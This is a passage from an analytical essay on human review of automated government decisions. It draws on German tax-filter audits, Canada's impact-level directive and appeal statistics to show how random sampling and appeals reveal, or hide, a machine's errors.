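The change also affected how much attention each taxpayer could expect. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, welcomed the bill behind the 2017 rules. It said the bill would make economy a consideration in the authorities' duty to investigate and allow them to consider groups of cases instead of each case individually. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warned parliament that a systematic distortion in a fully automated process could affect the taxpayers of an entire state or tax year. It also proposed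 judging the filter by whether it selects more returns with errors than a random draw would. An office can check this only if officials examine the random cases as carefully as the flagged ones.

The automated share is well below the 80% in the invented example. Thuringia's finance ministry reports in *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025* that computers handled about 38% of employees' returns without an official, compared with 12% for people with income from a business, self-employment, farming or rent. Automation is meant to let officials concentrate on significant cases and to shorten waiting times, but the average wait for an employee's tax bill rose by almost six days, to 41.4. The ministry attributes delays to changed filing deadlines, which made many returns arrive at once.

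The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors examined whether officials reviewed the random cases in full. They looked at 488 of them and found flaws in 293, or 60%. A flaw could be a legal mistake with a possible effect on the tax or a failure to investigate the facts, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the tax bills were wrong. But the auditors saw no difference between how thoroughly officials reviewed the random cases and how thoroughly they reviewed cases where they only had to deal with flagged points. Officials made inquiries in just one random case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they skipped simple checks such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace.

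The sample was easily large enough to estimate the error rate, provided reviewers actually examine the cases. The state had reduced it from 3% of cases to 2%, the rate used elsewhere in Germany, but 2% of more than 1.3 million income-tax assessments a year is still about 26,000 cases.

Poor reviews of the random cases also weaken the filter, because the national working groups that adjust its rules rely mostly on results from the random sample. An error that officials overlook there makes the filter appear better than it is. Staff had also recorded taxpayers' data incorrectly in almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined.

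The auditors blamed vague national instructions, which called only for a "deeper" review. They wanted the instructions to require officials to request the necessary documents, record their reasoning and ignore any minimum amount. They also proposed that a supervisor sign off the random cases. The state tax office replied that it had since trained its staff, that most of the flawed cases predated the training, and that officials were already changing more returns. It agreed to look again at the instructions but said the supervisor's signature didn't fit national plans for approving tax decisions.

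Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin found similar problems. Bavaria's finance ministry decided against special quality teams for the random cases because it knew of no evidence from other states that such teams helped. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, 2025) records the auditors' reply that only one state had such teams, so comparing states could hardly have produced that evidence. The ministry chose training instead, and the auditors said they were largely satisfied. Their follow-up gives no new error rate, so it doesn't show whether the reviews improved.

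Germany's tax offices have also tried to divide officials' time in advance. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfaellen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) describes three classes based on a forecast of each taxpayer's risk. The class is meant to guide how intensively officials work on the next return, much like the three and 18 minutes in the example. The Bavarian auditors found serious defects in this model and advised the ministry to stop using it until someone had established whether it was worth the cost. In November 2024 the ministry was still preparing a comparison of two of the classes to allow a proper evaluation.

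### Canada's impact levels

Canada ties human involvement to the harm a system could do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four impact levels.

| Level | Likely impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
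| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

At levels III and IV, a person must also intervene at specific points before the final decision. The department head must approve a level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

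In the invented example, a system at level II could decide 80% of cases alone, while one at level III could decide none. The directive has no intermediate level at which a person must decide only the refusals. An office near the boundary therefore has a strong reason to hope for level II, because at level III it would need five times as many hours to give each reviewed case the same thirty minutes.

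Departments complete a questionnaire about their own projects, covering matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests. The percentage score determines the project's impact level, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains. An older version of the instructions told departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they didn't know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk could lower the impact level and, with it, the amount of human involvement.

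The level is set for the whole project, so it applies to easy and difficult cases alike. A housing-benefit system might reach level III if its refusals could cause families to lose their homes, and a person would then have to approve even straightforward claims. A department might avoid this by building a separate system that can only grant claims and having it assessed on its own.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't avoid it by adding an official who approves everything. The department must still assess the project, test it for bias and develop a way to monitor its results.

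Federal auditors at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported in *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* that the immigration department had not monitored its automated tool for assessing eligibility. The department therefore didn't know whether the tool was shortening waits overall or causing unintended differences in how applicants were treated. It had reason to check, because the size and age of its backlogs differed by country of citizenship in seven of the eight programmes the auditors examined. In a statement on the audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2023) said that about 99,000 refugees were waiting for a decision at the end of 2022. The audit doesn't show that the tool caused any of the differences in backlogs, but it does show that an office can adopt automation to save time without checking whether the people who still depend on an official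 wait less.

The Canadian government amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. An earlier government proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have departments record every complaint and every human override of the system and use these records to correct problems, although the override records would have the same weakness as any override rate.

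Outsiders still struggle to see how people and machines share the work. In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal bodies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found that the register describes the technology but obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to operate it. They studied only the entries, so a department may supervise a system well without the register showing it. But an applicant can't learn from such an entry whether an official is likely to spend three minutes or thirty reading her file.

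### Who asks for a review

An office that must review decisions only on request can automate almost as much as one with no duty at all, so the value of review depends on who asks for it. In the invented example, 200 of the 20,000 people refused automatically should have been approved. In the next table, the number of appeals stays at 1,000, and officials are assumed to correct 60% of the wrongful refusals they review.

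| Share of the 200 who appeal | Wrongful refusals officials see | Corrected | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the same as everyone else | 10 | 6 | 194 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| 90% | 180 | 108 | 92 |

There is some reason to expect the higher rates. The warehouse worker knows that she left her job in March, whereas most people whom the machine correctly refused have no such mistake to point out. But she has to learn that the old job was the reason for the refusal, and Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals. An average rate can hide these differences. If 80 of 100 well-advised people appeal and only 20 of 100 others do, the overall rate is 50%, but the others are four times as likely never to get a hearing.

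Thuringia's tax offices completed 877,366 assessments in 2025 and received 101,755 objections. That is nearly 12 objections for every 100 assessments, although the true appeal rate is lower because people also objected to other official notices. Almost 15,500 objections came from property owners, most of whom doubted that the new property tax was constitutional, an objection that an official can't resolve by rechecking the figures in a file.

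Taxpayers went to court over only 6% of the tax offices' decisions on objections. The tax court closed 1,235 cases in 2025. Taxpayers withdrew 458 of them, and the two sides settled 505. The court ruled for the tax office in 217 and at least partly for the taxpayer in 55. Taxpayers therefore succeeded at least partly in about a fifth of the judgments, and some of those who settled probably also got part of what they wanted.

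The ministry's figures don't separate automated assessments from those officials handled, and they don't cover taxpayers' income or education. They show that people use a right to object when it is familiar, but they can't be used to test Huq's prediction about which people use it. A benefit office could test that prediction by comparing those who appeal with everyone it refused, using information it already holds, such as age, income and language.

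The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the machine's accuracy. Officials see 100 justified appeals if the machine wrongly refuses 200 people and half of them appeal, or if it wrongly refuses 2,000 and 5% appeal. To tell these situations apart, officials have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

Appeals reveal almost nothing about errors in the applicant's favour. If 1% of the 60,000 confident approvals were wrong, 600 applicants would benefit from such errors. In the 488 random cases in the German tax audit, officials had undercharged taxpayers by more than €184,000 and overcharged them by less than €9,000. The auditors were looking mainly for lost revenue, which may exaggerate the difference, but even taxpayers who read their bills carefully would have had reason to challenge only the overcharges.

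An office that corrected its machine using only successful appeals would learn where the machine had been too strict but not where it had been too generous, so each correction would make it more generous. Competitors sometimes challenge approvals, for example when a household that was refused a flat objects that the household chosen for it didn't qualify. Most benefits and tax refunds have no competing applicants, so the office has to select some approvals at random and have officials check them as thoroughly as German law already demands.
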